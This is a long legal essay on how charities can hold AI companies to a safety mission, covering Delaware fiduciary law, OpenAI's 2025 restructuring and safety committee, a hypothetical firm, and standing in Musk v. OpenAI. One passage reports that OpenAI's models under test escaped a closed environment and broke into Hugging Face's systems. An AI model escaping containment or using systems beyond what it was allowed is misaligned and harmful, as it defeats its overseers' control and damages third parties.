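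This changes when outsiders own even a few of the subsidiary's shares. Sinclair Oil owned about 97% of a Venezuelan subsidiary. In *Levien v. Sinclair Oil Corporation* (1969), the Court of Chancery wrote that a director of both parent and subsidiary "owes the same duty of good management to both". The Delaware Supreme Court later held Sinclair liable for preventing the subsidiary from enforcing a contract against another Sinclair company.

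Morris James' *Directors Designated By Investors Owe Fiduciary Duties to the Company* explains that directors owe their duties to the company and all its stockholders, even if one investor secured their seats. The Delaware Court of Chancery applied this rule in *In re Trados Inc. Shareholder Litigation* (2013), which involved a software company whose venture investors held preferred stock that entitled them to be paid before common stockholders. The investors' representatives on the board helped approve a $60 million sale that left the common stockholders with nothing. The court held that the directors had to honor the investors' contractual rights but otherwise owed their loyalty to the common stockholders. The directors escaped liability because they proved that the common stock had been worthless before the sale.

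Under *Trados*, a subsidiary's directors must respect any special rights that the charter gives the charity's shares, but they need not favor the charity beyond those rights.

### Directors who sit on both boards

A charity can try to hold a for-profit subsidiary to its mission by putting the same people on both boards. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) reported that every director of OpenAI's for-profit company also sat on the foundation's board, and that Zico Kolter was the only foundation director who did not sit on the company's board. An agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) still refers to the two boards' "respective fiduciary duties", and the shared directors must take annual training on how those duties differ.

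According to the Court of Chancery, quoted in Davies' *Governance Insights 2025* (2025), such directors have no conflict when the interests of the two groups they serve are aligned, but they cannot fully satisfy both duties when those interests diverge.

*Weinberger v. UOP* (1983) is the classic example. Signal owned 50.5% of UOP and wanted the rest. Two people who sat on both boards used UOP's information to prepare a study for Signal. The study concluded that any price up to $24 a share would be a good investment for Signal, but they did not show it to UOP's other directors. Signal paid $21 a share. The Delaware Supreme Court held that Signal had not dealt fairly with UOP's other stockholders. Open Casebook's *Weinberger v. UOP, Inc* explains that the business judgment rule does not protect a controlling stockholder's dealings with its company, and that the controller must prove they were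 fair. Under Delaware's newer rules, a company can often avoid having to prove fairness by getting approval from independent directors or from the other stockholders.

### Rewriting duties by contract

From 2019 to 2025, OpenAI avoided most of these problems by not using a corporation for its business. Delaware allows the agreement that governs an LLC or a limited partnership to expand, restrict or eliminate fiduciary duties. If the agreement doesn't mention them, the usual duties apply. The agreement cannot remove the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, which stops the parties from using the agreement's terms in bad faith to defeat their bargain. A corporation's charter, by contrast, cannot abolish the directors' duty of loyalty outright, even if Laster is right that it can narrow or redirect that duty.

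OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that relied on donations. Fried and Reiter observe that a charity controls it today because of that origin, whereas Ben & Jerry's and Anthropic deliberately chose their mission guardians. In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit partnership, moved employees into it and let investors buy stakes. The nonprofit wholly owned OpenAI GP LLC, the company that managed the business. The nonprofit's board could therefore run the business through that company, whereas a stockholder can usually only choose directors. Microsoft later bought a minority stake in an LLC lower in the structure. According to ProMarket, the nonprofit also promised that a majority of its board would be independent, which it defined narrowly as owning no equity in the for-profit business.

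OpenAI had every investor sign an agreement that put the mission ahead of profit. In large purple boxes at the start of the paperwork, it warned them that the business might never make a profit and had no obligation to. It also told them that it would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in and set lower caps for later investors. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

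The 100-fold cap was very loose. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, calculates that 100 times Microsoft's $13 billion investment would be $1.3 trillion. Until it received that much, Microsoft would have had the same reason as any other investor to want higher profits.

The agreement would probably have helped the nonprofit in court, because an investor who sued over profit given up for safety would have been objecting to terms that the investor had signed. The nonprofit's direct control also mattered. In a second letter, from May 2025, Not For Private Gain (2025) argued that because the nonprofit's board managed the business, its duty to the charitable purpose covered business decisions, and that this gave the attorneys general a way to oversee those decisions.

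Employees and investors still had financial interests under the agreement. When the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, about 95% of employees threatened to leave. Many of them owned equity, and a planned share sale valued the business at around $86 billion. Altman returned within days. Investors put in another $6.6 billion in late 2024, but The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* reports that this money would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a more traditional for-profit company. OpenAI could not make new investors accept the terms that bound earlier ones.

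In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general that the LLC would become a PBC and "operate subject to the same mission as the nonprofit". A few days earlier, Not For Private Gain had objected in its letter that the directors' duty would change, because a PBC's directors only have to balance the mission against other interests. The nonprofit could dismiss directors who put profit first, but their replacements would owe the same duties and "might be required to make the same choice".

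The campaign was right about the change in duty but probably wrong about the replacements. Because the PBC statute rarely requires any particular choice, replacements who cared about safety could lawfully put it first, though they would not have to. The letter's main suggestion was that the attorneys general require OpenAI to state in the PBC's charter that directors owe their primary duty to the mission, which would have obliged the replacements to put safety first.

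### Tax limits on a charity that owns a business

OpenAI's wording also helped protect the nonprofit's tax exemption. A charity can lose its exemption if its activities benefit private interests too much, which is a risk when investors share in its main work. In 2004, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) considered a milder case, in which a university and a video-training company formed an LLC to train teachers. Each owned half and chose three of the six directors, but the university alone approved the curriculum, the training materials and the instructors. The IRS ruled that the venture did not endanger the university's exemption.

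For an AI charity, the closest equivalent to approving the curriculum would be approving model releases. Aprill and colleagues found that OpenAI's agreements followed the ruling's guidance, although the ruling did not strictly apply to OpenAI's companies.

A charity pays tax on profits from a business unrelated to its purpose, and it can lose its tax exemption if too much of its income comes from that business. It can avoid this risk by owning the business through a subsidiary that pays corporate tax. If the subsidiary makes $1 billion in taxable profit, it owes $210 million in federal tax, and the charity normally receives the subsidiary's dividends tax-free. A charity therefore has a good tax reason to keep the business in a separate company, even though the separation makes it harder to impose the charity's purpose there.

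Private foundations, which typically get their money from one family or company, also face the limit on business holdings that helps make Danish-style ownership rare in America. The limit forced the Kirby foundation to sell its Alleghany stock. Since 2018 the law has exempted foundations that own all of a business's voting stock and receive all its profits, but this doesn't help a company that needs outside investors.

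Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* notes that it therefore does not have to pay out 5% of its assets each year, as private foundations do. Its stake in the company is worth close to $200 billion, so a 5% payout would be about $10 billion a year. As a public charity, it is also exempt from the limit on private foundations' business holdings, which would be hard to reconcile with its 26% stake and its power to appoint the company's board.

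Tax law does little to hold a charity to a particular mission. Aprill and colleagues explain that the IRS can ensure a charity's assets serve a valid charitable purpose, but generally does not care whether it is the exact purpose stated in the charity's certificate.

### A halt that costs $10 billion

Suppose Fernhill has prospered. A charity called the Fernhill Foundation, whose purpose is to protect the public from dangerous AI, owns 26% of the equity and appoints every director. Outside investors own the other 74%. A new model has failed the biological weapons test. If Fernhill releases the model and nothing goes wrong, the company will be worth $200 billion. If it halts the release, as the foundation wants, it will be worth $190 billion.

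The foundation would bear $2.6 billion of the $10 billion loss, and the investors would bear $7.4 billion. The investors will complain that the foundation is giving away their money. The foundation's directors also have to justify the halt, because $2.6 billion would pay for a great deal of vaccine research. They may lawfully decide that the halt does more for the public, but a charity with most of its wealth in one company has its own financial reason to favor a release.

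| Legal form | Who can order the halt | What investors could argue |
|---|---|---|
| LLC with a mission-first agreement | The foundation, as manager | The foundation acted in bad faith |
| Ordinary corporation | The directors | The directors served the foundation at the company's expense |
| PBC | The directors | The directors were uninformed or conflicted, or no sensible person would have ordered the halt |

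The LLC's investors accepted this risk when they signed. They would need evidence that safety was a pretext, for example that the foundation wanted to help another AI company it owned.

In an ordinary corporation, the directors need a reason connected to the company's value. Suppose the only danger to stockholders is a disaster that makes Fernhill worthless. Halting then makes financial sense if the chance of that disaster is above 5%:

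$$\frac{\$10\text{ billion}}{\$200\text{ billion}} = 5\%$$

If the directors put the chance at 1%, the release would cost stockholders $2 billion in expected losses and the halt $10 billion. The foundation also counts the people who might die, so it could find a 1% chance intolerable. Directors who serve only Fernhill could still order the halt and cite the danger to the company, and a court would be unlikely to second-guess their calculation. Sharing directors gives the foundation closer control of Fernhill, but if most of Fernhill's directors also sit on the foundation's board, investors gain their best argument in court, which is that the directors were really acting for the foundation. The directors might then have to prove that the halt was fair to the company.

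If Fernhill is a PBC, its directors can consider the possible deaths directly. If the company's stated benefit also matches the foundation's purpose, much of the conflict disappears. But people who sit on both boards must consider only that purpose when acting for the foundation, and must also weigh the investors' $7.4 billion when acting for the company. Fernhill could remove this difference with a charter clause that requires directors to ignore profit in safety decisions, as OpenAI's charter now does.

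The release rule needs to change for a company like this, because members of the foundation's board would count as independent under Fernhill's definition even though investors could call them conflicted. Fernhill could reserve its four independent seats for people outside the foundation and give the Class S share to the foundation. The foundation's board would then approve or refuse a release in its own name, and no company director would have to serve both organizations in a single vote. Investors could still argue that the foundation is a controlling stockholder that owes them fair treatment, because it appoints the company's whole board. The charter should therefore state that the foundation may use its veto only to serve its charitable purpose, even when that costs the other stockholders money.

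## OpenAI's 2025 restructuring and the attorneys general's conditions

In 2025 OpenAI's nonprofit, like the Fernhill Foundation, faced the problem of how to control a company that other people mostly own. OpenAI had first proposed, in December 2024, that the nonprofit give up control. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would hold a minority stake and fund charitable work. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, pressed OpenAI to change the plan, and in May 2025 OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge.

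Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists her aims as putting the safety mission ahead of investors' financial interests, keeping the nonprofit in control, and getting it a fair deal. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI and Attorney General Rob Bonta's office signed on October 27, sets out California's conditions. Jennings issued a statement of no objection the next day, on largely the same terms, and OpenAI completed the restructuring.

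### A small stake and all the seats

At closing, the OpenAI Foundation owned 26% of OpenAI Group PBC, Microsoft about 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors 47%. New investment shrinks those percentages. In March 2026, according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. If all of it bought new shares, the foundation's stake fell to about 22%:

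$$26\% \times \frac{852 - 122}{852} \approx 22.3\%$$

Regardless of that percentage, the foundation alone appoints every director as long as it holds one share of OpenAI's Class N stock, according to Fried and Reiter, who quote the company's charter. The foundation can also remove directors, and holders of two-thirds of the votes outside the foundation can dismiss up to a third of the board in any 12 months. Microsoft held 27% at closing, more than a third of the 74% outside the foundation, so it could have blocked such a dismissal by itself if each share carried one vote. Investors can therefore dismiss some directors they think care too much about the mission, but the foundation would choose the replacements.

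Bracy (2026) and co-author Orson Aguilar point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the foundation could even sell its whole stake and still control the board. Both belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic groups. The coalition wants the Securities and Exchange Commission to pause OpenAI's listing, or attach conditions to it, until the company fully discloses such risks to investors.

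Investors should know about this power, but it helps the mission. If the foundation sold its shares, it would keep its control but lose its financial reason to favor releases. It also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) warns that the warrant could make the foundation favor speed over caution.

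### What needs the foundation's consent

While the foundation holds OpenAI's Class N stock, the company needs the foundation's written approval to amend the public benefit article of its charter, change its governance guidelines, or sell itself or its material assets. It also needs approval to issue more Class N stock, to create most other kinds of stock with the right to vote on directors, or to change its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder. This last protection covers changes made "by way of merger or otherwise", so it avoids the gap that left the Warner stockholders without a vote.

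These consent rights protect the company's structure much better than they control its operations. The foundation could block OpenAI from licensing one model's weights to another company only if the deal amounted to a sale of assets material to the whole group. For decisions about particular models, the attorneys general relied on a committee and on a rule about what directors may consider.

### The committee that can stop a release

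The Safety and Security Committee is part of the foundation's board, not the company's. It oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models, and it can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he attends its meetings as an observer and receives the same information as its directors.

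The committee's authority comes from a written resolution that the foundation's board passed in September 2024. The memorandum also requires a contract between the foundation and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security. Section 122(18) allows such a contract because the foundation is a stockholder. OpenAI had published neither the resolution nor the contract by September 2026, so outsiders could not tell exactly how the right worked.

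It is unclear whether the committee must approve each release or can only halt one. The memorandum ties the committee's right to existing practice, and Kolter has testified about a "final review" of models. Both suggest that the committee normally sees a model before its release.

### Directors who may not count the money

Under an unusual rule in OpenAI Group's charter, directors "must solely consider the Mission" on safety and security issues, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests or any other interest. Directors who follow the rule fulfill their fiduciary duties, and the charter shields them from any liability for doing so.

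The rule can change a board's decision. In the earlier example of a PBC's balance, a board that put 60% of the weight on money would release the model. Under OpenAI's rule, only the scores for the public benefit count, so withholding wins by 7 to 4. But the directors choose the scores, and one who thinks humanity gains from quick access to the model could reverse them.

The rule also might not exclude money altogether. A director could argue that OpenAI cannot pursue its mission without revenue. In *The Punctilio of Humanity*, Latsonas (2026) describes the reasoning that large-scale research requires capital, so profit becomes part of the solution. A director who sincerely reasons this way is arguably considering only the mission.

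The wording of the mission therefore matters. In 2019, OpenAI's stated goal was artificial general intelligence that is "safe and benefits all of humanity", but the current version omits "safe". *OpenAI Report Card*, a coalition's assessment of the deal after one year, counts the omission against the company. Jesse Fried told Gioino that the change was "not that consequential" because the attorneys general still require a focus on safety and the foundation keeps its veto. The change probably matters little to the veto, but the old wording would have given a cautious director a better argument in a meeting.

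The attorneys general also wanted the company to keep the "OpenAI Charter", the statement of principles on its website. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. California's memorandum requires the company only to publish the charter, while the Delaware Department of Justice describes the company as using the charter's principles. Not For Private Gain notes that the promise would be legally binding only if it were in the company's certificate of incorporation, and it is not.

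### May a charter narrow the balance?

On safety questions, OpenAI's charter bars directors from considering two of the three interests that the PBC statute requires them to balance. Delaware's courts have not yet decided whether a charter may do that.

Supporters of the rule can cite section 141(a), as the memorandum does, because it lets a charter limit the board's authority. The PBC statute tells directors to balance the interests when managing the company, but it does not clearly require a new balance in every decision. OpenAI's charter presents the rule as the result of balancing, with directors considering money when they set prices or raise funds but only the mission when they decide on safety. Investors bought their shares on those terms. In its May 2025 letter, Not For Private Gain assumed that the certificate of incorporation could change the directors' default duties. Laster's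 tentative view that a charter can redirect those duties also supports the rule.

An opponent would reply that giving an interest no weight is not balancing it. The duty to balance is mandatory, and the legislature did not let companies change it by charter, though it did let them change another rule in the same section that way. The PBC rules also override general corporate law where the two differ, so section 141(a) may not make the clause valid. The clause also excludes interests other than profit, since hospitals that would lose a useful model and employees who would lose their jobs because of a halt count only as part of humanity.

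The supporters' argument seems stronger, because the statute sets no weights and a company can put safety first in one area while still balancing interests across its whole business. Jennings's insistence on the clause would not bind a judge, but it makes a challenge less attractive. A cautious board would lose little if a court struck the clause down, since ordinary PBC directors may already put safety first. The ruling would instead help directors who want to weigh profit when deciding whether to release a model.

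### Who decides what counts as safety

The charter does not define "safety and security issues." Under the memorandum, the phrase covers everything that committee members do or decide in that role, so the committee can bring a question under the rule by taking it up. Otherwise the company's directors have to recognize such an issue themselves, and managers control much of what the directors hear. Not For Private Gain observed in September 2026 that OpenAI had never publicly explained how it interprets the phrase.

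The rule clearly applies when a model fails a biological weapons test. It is less clear whether it applies to cutting the testing budget or signing a military contract, and it may not cover lobbying against a safety law at all.

Some decisions that matter for safety also come long before a release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 AI agents took part in the attack. On June 27 OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4 the agents caused one of OpenAI's own servers to crash. OpenAI fixed the server and restarted its cyber tests three days later.

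These were safety and security decisions by any ordinary definition, so the mission-only rule should have applied to any that reached the company's board. Outsiders don't know whether the committee heard about them at the time, but OpenAI later said the committee would oversee its investigation. A power to halt releases could not have prevented the attack, because no release was involved.

### The first year

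When the restructuring closed, seven of the foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who run banks that are OpenAI customers, joined both boards in July 2026. The attorneys general had given OpenAI a year to have a second director join Kolter in serving only on the foundation's board. On September 9, about six weeks before the deadline, the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust.

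California's text refers to a "current" foundation director, which suggests that somebody already serving on both boards would leave the company's board. OpenAI added a newcomer instead. The *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that this met the requirement, "but just barely". Nine of the foundation's 11 directors still serve on both boards. Kolter and Christiano would need votes from four of those nine to form a majority for replacing a company director.

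OpenAI defends the overlap as a way "to avoid fragmented governance". The overlap does help keep directors informed, since those who attend the company's meetings are more likely to know about a launch before it happens. But Kolter gets that information as an observer, without owing duties to investors, and OpenAI has said the second foundation-only director would be an observer too. OpenAI could give more foundation directors the same role and keep most of the benefit. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that OpenAI did not respond when asked what safeguards would preserve the foundation's independence.

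Kolter testified in May 2026, in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said there had been no pushback. His testimony is the best public evidence that the committee does more than approve what management proposes. But Not For Private Gain, which reports the testimony, gives no dates, models or reasons, so the delays may have come before the restructuring or concerned minor matters.

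The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. The foundation could change this without asking the attorneys general, because the memorandum requires the company to supply the staff and resources the foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree, the foundation's board decides.

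OpenAI is also preparing to sell shares to the public. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported in June that the company had confidentially filed the first paperwork but had not decided on timing. In August, OpenAI's chief financial officer told employees that it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the foundation's Class N rights and the committee's contract will remain in force after a listing.

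### Controls that respond to the wrong events

Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA argues in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* that OpenAI's structure creates real friction but "fires on the wrong triggers". According to the abstract on LexBlog, the public benefit corporation form was meant to protect directors who give up profit for a mission, but because OpenAI started with a mission and added profit later, the form now protects directors who give up some of the mission for profit. He argues that charter clauses excusing directors from damages therefore cover the decisions that most need policing, and that a mission as broad as OpenAI's gives a court no standard for judging how directors balance it against profit.

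This describes most of OpenAI's business well, including its prices, fundraising and contracts for computing power. It fits safety decisions less well, because the charter bars directors from weighing profit in them. A director who did so anyway would be breaking the charter and could not simply claim to have weighed the interests differently.

Muchin Goldblatt also argues that no version of the PBC form would address the most serious risks, such as steady commercial pressure that never triggers a formal check, or government demands that no private company can resist. The Hugging Face incident supports the point about formal checks, because staff made the important decisions during testing. On government demands, Muchin Goldblatt compares how Anthropic and OpenAI responded when Anthropic clashed with the Department of Defense in February 2026. Anthropic resisted, while OpenAI, which had more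 elaborate controls, did not visibly do so. Muchin Goldblatt attributes the difference to the leaders' conviction, not to corporate form.

One dispute between two companies and a government is weak evidence for that. OpenAI's leaders may have thought that working with the Pentagon served the mission, in which case no control had failed. Still, a committee will not stop anything if it agrees with management or nobody consults it. Muchin Goldblatt grants that a structure can at least make failures visible and give them consequences. For OpenAI, that would require publishing the committee's contract and the resolution behind it.

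The *OpenAI Report Card* focuses on conflicts of interest. About two months after signing the memorandum, OpenAI agreed to a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, in which Sam Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, personally owned shares. The memorandum requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent but lets the company's board decide who counts as independent.

The attorneys general have defended the deal. Jennings said it "requires primacy for safety and security". California's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) says the concessions ensure that OpenAI uses charitable assets for their intended purpose. Both offices promised to keep watching OpenAI, and California is now investigating the Hugging Face incident.

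### Changing the conditions, or breaking them

OpenAI's protections are spread over several documents, and some are much easier to change than others.

| Protection | Where it is written | Who must agree to change it |
|---|---|---|
| The foundation's right to appoint directors | Company charter | The company's board, its stockholders and the foundation |
| The mission-only rule | Company charter | The company's board, its stockholders and the foundation |
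| The committee's approval right | Contract | The company and the foundation |
| The committee's general authority | Foundation board resolution | The foundation's board |
| California's conditions | Memorandum | OpenAI and the attorney general |

The contract is less secure than it looks because nine people sit on both parties' boards. The parties must send California any material amendment and give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. The foundation must also give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company or weaker Class N rights. California's attorney general can hire experts at the foundation's expense to review such a change. The notice requirement creates no veto power, so an attorney general who objected would have to persuade OpenAI or go to court within three weeks.

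The two parties can agree to end the memorandum without anyone else's consent, but neither can end it alone. Fried told Gioino that if the structure lowered OpenAI's share price in a listing, it "wouldn't surprise me" if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the deal. A future attorney general with different priorities could agree to the change.

The memorandum sets no fine for breaking its conditions and sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Bonta's decision not to object depended on OpenAI's information being accurate, and his office reserved all its rights. Fried and Reiter take this to mean that the attorneys general could halt the new structure. Unwinding it would be drastic now that investors have put in many billions of dollars, so a judge would more likely order OpenAI to do what it promised, such as restoring a power it had taken from the committee. Jennings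 has said her office is willing to go to court.

### The release rule on OpenAI's model

Suppose Fernhill copies this structure. The Fernhill Foundation appoints all seven company directors, and a three-member committee of the foundation's board oversees safety. The new model has failed the biological weapons test, and halting its release would cost stockholders $10 billion.

Fernhill's directors may no longer consider that $10 billion. The five who favor release can still vote for it if they honestly think the filters are good enough and the model will do more good than harm. The committee can then stop them. But if its only power is to halt releases, and one member is away while the other two disagree with each other, the model is released.

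The chief executive might also avoid the committee by calling the launch a limited preview for business customers, or by treating the failed test as a question of product quality. Fernhill's charter could close both gaps:

Every decision about how to test, contain or release a model counts as a safety and security issue, and the Safety and Security Committee decides which other decisions do. If a model fails the safety test, the corporation may not give outsiders access to it until a majority of all the committee's members approve in writing.

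The second sentence gives the committee broad power. The committee could call a price cut a safety issue by arguing that cheaper access lets more people use the model, and Fernhill's directors would then have to set the price without considering profit. Investors would want a narrower definition, or at least a right to ask a court whether the committee had decided in good faith.

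## Who can go to court to enforce a mission

If Fernhill ignores its new clause, only someone with standing, the legal right to bring that particular claim, can ask a court to enforce it. Most people have no standing to enforce a company's charter, and that generally includes the people a dangerous model might kill. Six groups can at least argue that they can enforce a mission, each under a different body of law.

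| Who sues | Source of the right | What they must show | What a court can order | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State attorney general | Common law and charity statutes | A charity is misusing its assets or abandoning its purpose | A halt, repayment, removal of directors | Nobody can make an attorney general sue |
| A charity's directors | State charity law | The same | A halt, or damages paid to the charity | They have to sue their colleagues |
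| Donors | The terms of the gift, and trust law in some states | They gave for a specific purpose that the charity abandoned | Use of the gift as agreed | Many gifts have no written terms |
| PBC stockholders | Delaware corporate law | They own enough stock, and directors failed to balance the three interests | A halt or a declaration, rarely damages | The legal test favors directors |
| Enforcers of a purpose trust | The trust agreement and state trust law | Trustees broke the trust's terms | Orders to the trustees, or new trustees | The suit targets the trustees, not the company |
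| Members of the public | Unfair competition law | They lost money or property through an unlawful or unfair practice | A halt, or return of what they lost | The law does not enforce the mission itself |

### Attorneys general

Charities exist to benefit the public, which can't go to court as a group, so English law gave the job of protecting them to the Crown's attorney general. American states inherited the arrangement. In California, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust until 1964, according to *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (Gonzalez Rogers, 2026), a federal court ruling in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Limiting who can sue also protects charities from lawsuits by anyone who dislikes how they spend their money.

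An attorney general can demand a charity's records and ask a court to block a transaction, make directors repay losses, or remove them from the board. California gives its attorney general ten years to bring such a case, much longer than a private plaintiff usually gets.

Attorneys general often settle, partly because they have few staff. In 2016, researchers at Columbia Law School and the Urban Institute reported that state offices nationwide had about 355 full-time staff overseeing charities. Trials are also risky because judges defer to directors' honest views on how to serve a charity's purpose, and the charity may pay its lawyers with money meant for its work. A settlement can also include terms that a judge would be unlikely to order. A court could have stopped OpenAI's restructuring if it found that the deal violated the company's charitable purpose, but it probably wouldn't have designed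 the safety committee and system of advance notice set out in the 2025 memorandum.

The drawback of a settlement is that it leaves the legal question open. The OpenAI memorandum did not establish how far a charity may go in giving up its stake in a business, and an attorney general who has accepted a deal will find it awkward to challenge it later.

In 2002 Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, asked the local court that supervises charitable trusts to intervene in a possible sale of Hershey Foods. Milton Hershey, the chocolate maker, had given his fortune to a trust that runs a school for poor children. The trust held about 77% of the votes in Hershey Foods, and more than half its money was in the company's stock. When news broke that July that the trustees wanted to sell, people in the town of Hershey feared for their jobs, and Fisher was running for governor. In early September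 the judge temporarily barred the trustees from agreeing to a sale. Two weeks later they voted 10 to 7 to turn down a $12.5 billion offer from Wrigley, the chewing gum company.

Fisher stopped one of the largest deals of the year within weeks, without having to prove at a full trial that the trustees had broken the trust. An attorney general could try the same if the OpenAI Foundation agreed to sell the company to a careless buyer.

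The Hershey case also shows a risk of relying on an attorney general. Fisher was mainly defending the town, while the trust existed for the school's children, who might well have been better off if the trust had kept less of its money in the chocolate company. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff, two law professors, later estimated that blocking the sale cost the trust about $850 million. An attorney general is usually an elected politician, and voters may care about something other than the charity's purpose. In California, voters might care about AI jobs and tax revenue at least as much as about the risk of biological weapons.

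### A charity's own directors

In 1964, *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* ended the California attorney general's exclusive right to sue to enforce a charity's mission. A minority of the college's trustees had sued to stop it from giving up osteopathy and becoming a conventional medical school, and the California Supreme Court let the suit proceed. The court reasoned that an attorney general cannot watch every charity, and that trustees are unlikely to flood a charity with lawsuits because they are few and already responsible for its affairs.

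California's Corporations Code now lets any director of a charitable corporation sue over a breach of charitable trust, as long as the attorney general receives notice. The other directors can't end the suit by voting that director off the board, because the California Supreme Court held in *Turner v. Victoria* (2023) that a director who lost her seat after suing could continue the case.

This law may well apply to the OpenAI Foundation, even though it is a Delaware corporation. OpenAI argued that Delaware law should decide who can sue. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed, because the nonprofit built up its charitable assets in California and does most of its work there. On that view, a foundation director such as Paul Christiano could ask a California court to stop the foundation from abandoning its purpose, even if none of the other ten directors agreed.

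The suit would be about the foundation's conduct, though. Christiano would have to show that the foundation was betraying its purpose by letting the company release a model, and his colleagues would answer that they honestly thought the release would benefit humanity. Directors also rarely sue people they have to work with, and a part-time director may have no money for lawyers.

Delaware gives directors of ordinary companies weaker rights to sue. In *Schoon v. Smith* (2008), its Supreme Court held that a director's position alone did not entitle him to sue on the corporation's behalf. Fernhill's two dissenters therefore can't assume that their board seats entitle them to sue.

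### Donors

A donor who gives money to a charity for its general purposes usually has no further say over it. If the money is for a specific purpose, the donor may have created a charitable trust, which some states let the donor enforce. In *L.B. Research and Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), a donor had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery and complained that UCLA had not hired a qualified person to fill it. A California appeals court let the donor sue.

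In 1997, by contrast, Connecticut's Supreme Court held that the Herzog Foundation couldn't sue the University of Bridgeport over a gift. The foundation had given the university money for nursing scholarships, and the university then closed its nursing school. The court ruled against the foundation because it had not reserved the right to sue when it made the gift. A donor who wants to hold an AI charity to a promise should put both the promise and the right to sue in writing, but Elon Musk put neither in writing when he gave money to OpenAI.

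### Musk v. OpenAI: the claims and the rulings before trial

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, a third of it for office space. He first sued in a California state court in February 2024, dropped that case in June, and filed a larger one in federal court in August. The federal case grew to 26 claims against OpenAI, Sam Altman, co-founder Greg Brockman, Microsoft and others.

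Two of Musk's claims against OpenAI and its leaders went to the jury. The first was breach of charitable trust. Musk argued that he had given money on the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and share its technology openly, and that its leaders had broken that condition. The second was unjust enrichment. He argued that they had broken an implied agreement with him and then unfairly kept the benefit of his money.

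Musk also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped OpenAI from moving toward a for-profit structure before the trial. To get one, a plaintiff normally has to show that they will probably win, that they will otherwise suffer harm money can't repair, and that the order would be fair and in the public interest. Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) explains why. No document recorded the terms of Musk's gifts, so he relied on emails. In September 2017 he had told the other founders that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to the nonprofit, and Altman replied, "I remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" The judge found the emails suggestive but called the existence of a trust "a toss-up", which wasn't enough for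 an injunction.

The rest of her reasoning favored Musk. She wrote that if a trust existed, an order protecting it would benefit the public, and that using tax-subsidized donations to fund a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit causes irreparable harm. But she didn't need to weigh that harm, because Musk had not shown that he would probably win. She offered an early trial instead, which didn't begin until April 2026, after OpenAI had finished its restructuring. When the law is unsettled, plaintiffs have trouble showing that they will probably win, so a company can usually complete a transaction before trial.

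In the same ruling she dismissed Musk's claim that OpenAI's directors had engaged in self-dealing. California allows such claims from the attorney general, anyone the attorney general authorizes, and a charity's current members, directors and officers. Musk and Shivon Zilis, who sued with him, were only former members. They had asked Attorney General Rob Bonta to authorize them but received no answer. Bonta's office later declined to join the lawsuit.

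OpenAI (2025) then tried to end the case without a trial, arguing that Musk had no standing as a donor and that no charitable trust existed. It also pointed out that most of his money had come through donor-advised funds, which are accounts run by other charities that legally own the money once it is donated. Gonzalez Rogers rejected the arguments about standing in January 2026. She relied on *Holt*, the UCLA case and a newer version of the Restatement of Trusts, an influential summary of American trust law. Under that version, the person who created a charitable trust can sue to enforce it. In her view, the donor-advised funds made no difference because they had passed on the money as Musk advised, and a stricter rule would leave many gifts unprotected.

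The judge left it to the trial to determine whether Musk had attached terms to his gifts to OpenAI. As evidence, Musk could use Brockman's private notes from November 2017, in which Brockman wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" and that converting it without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

### The trial and what it left open

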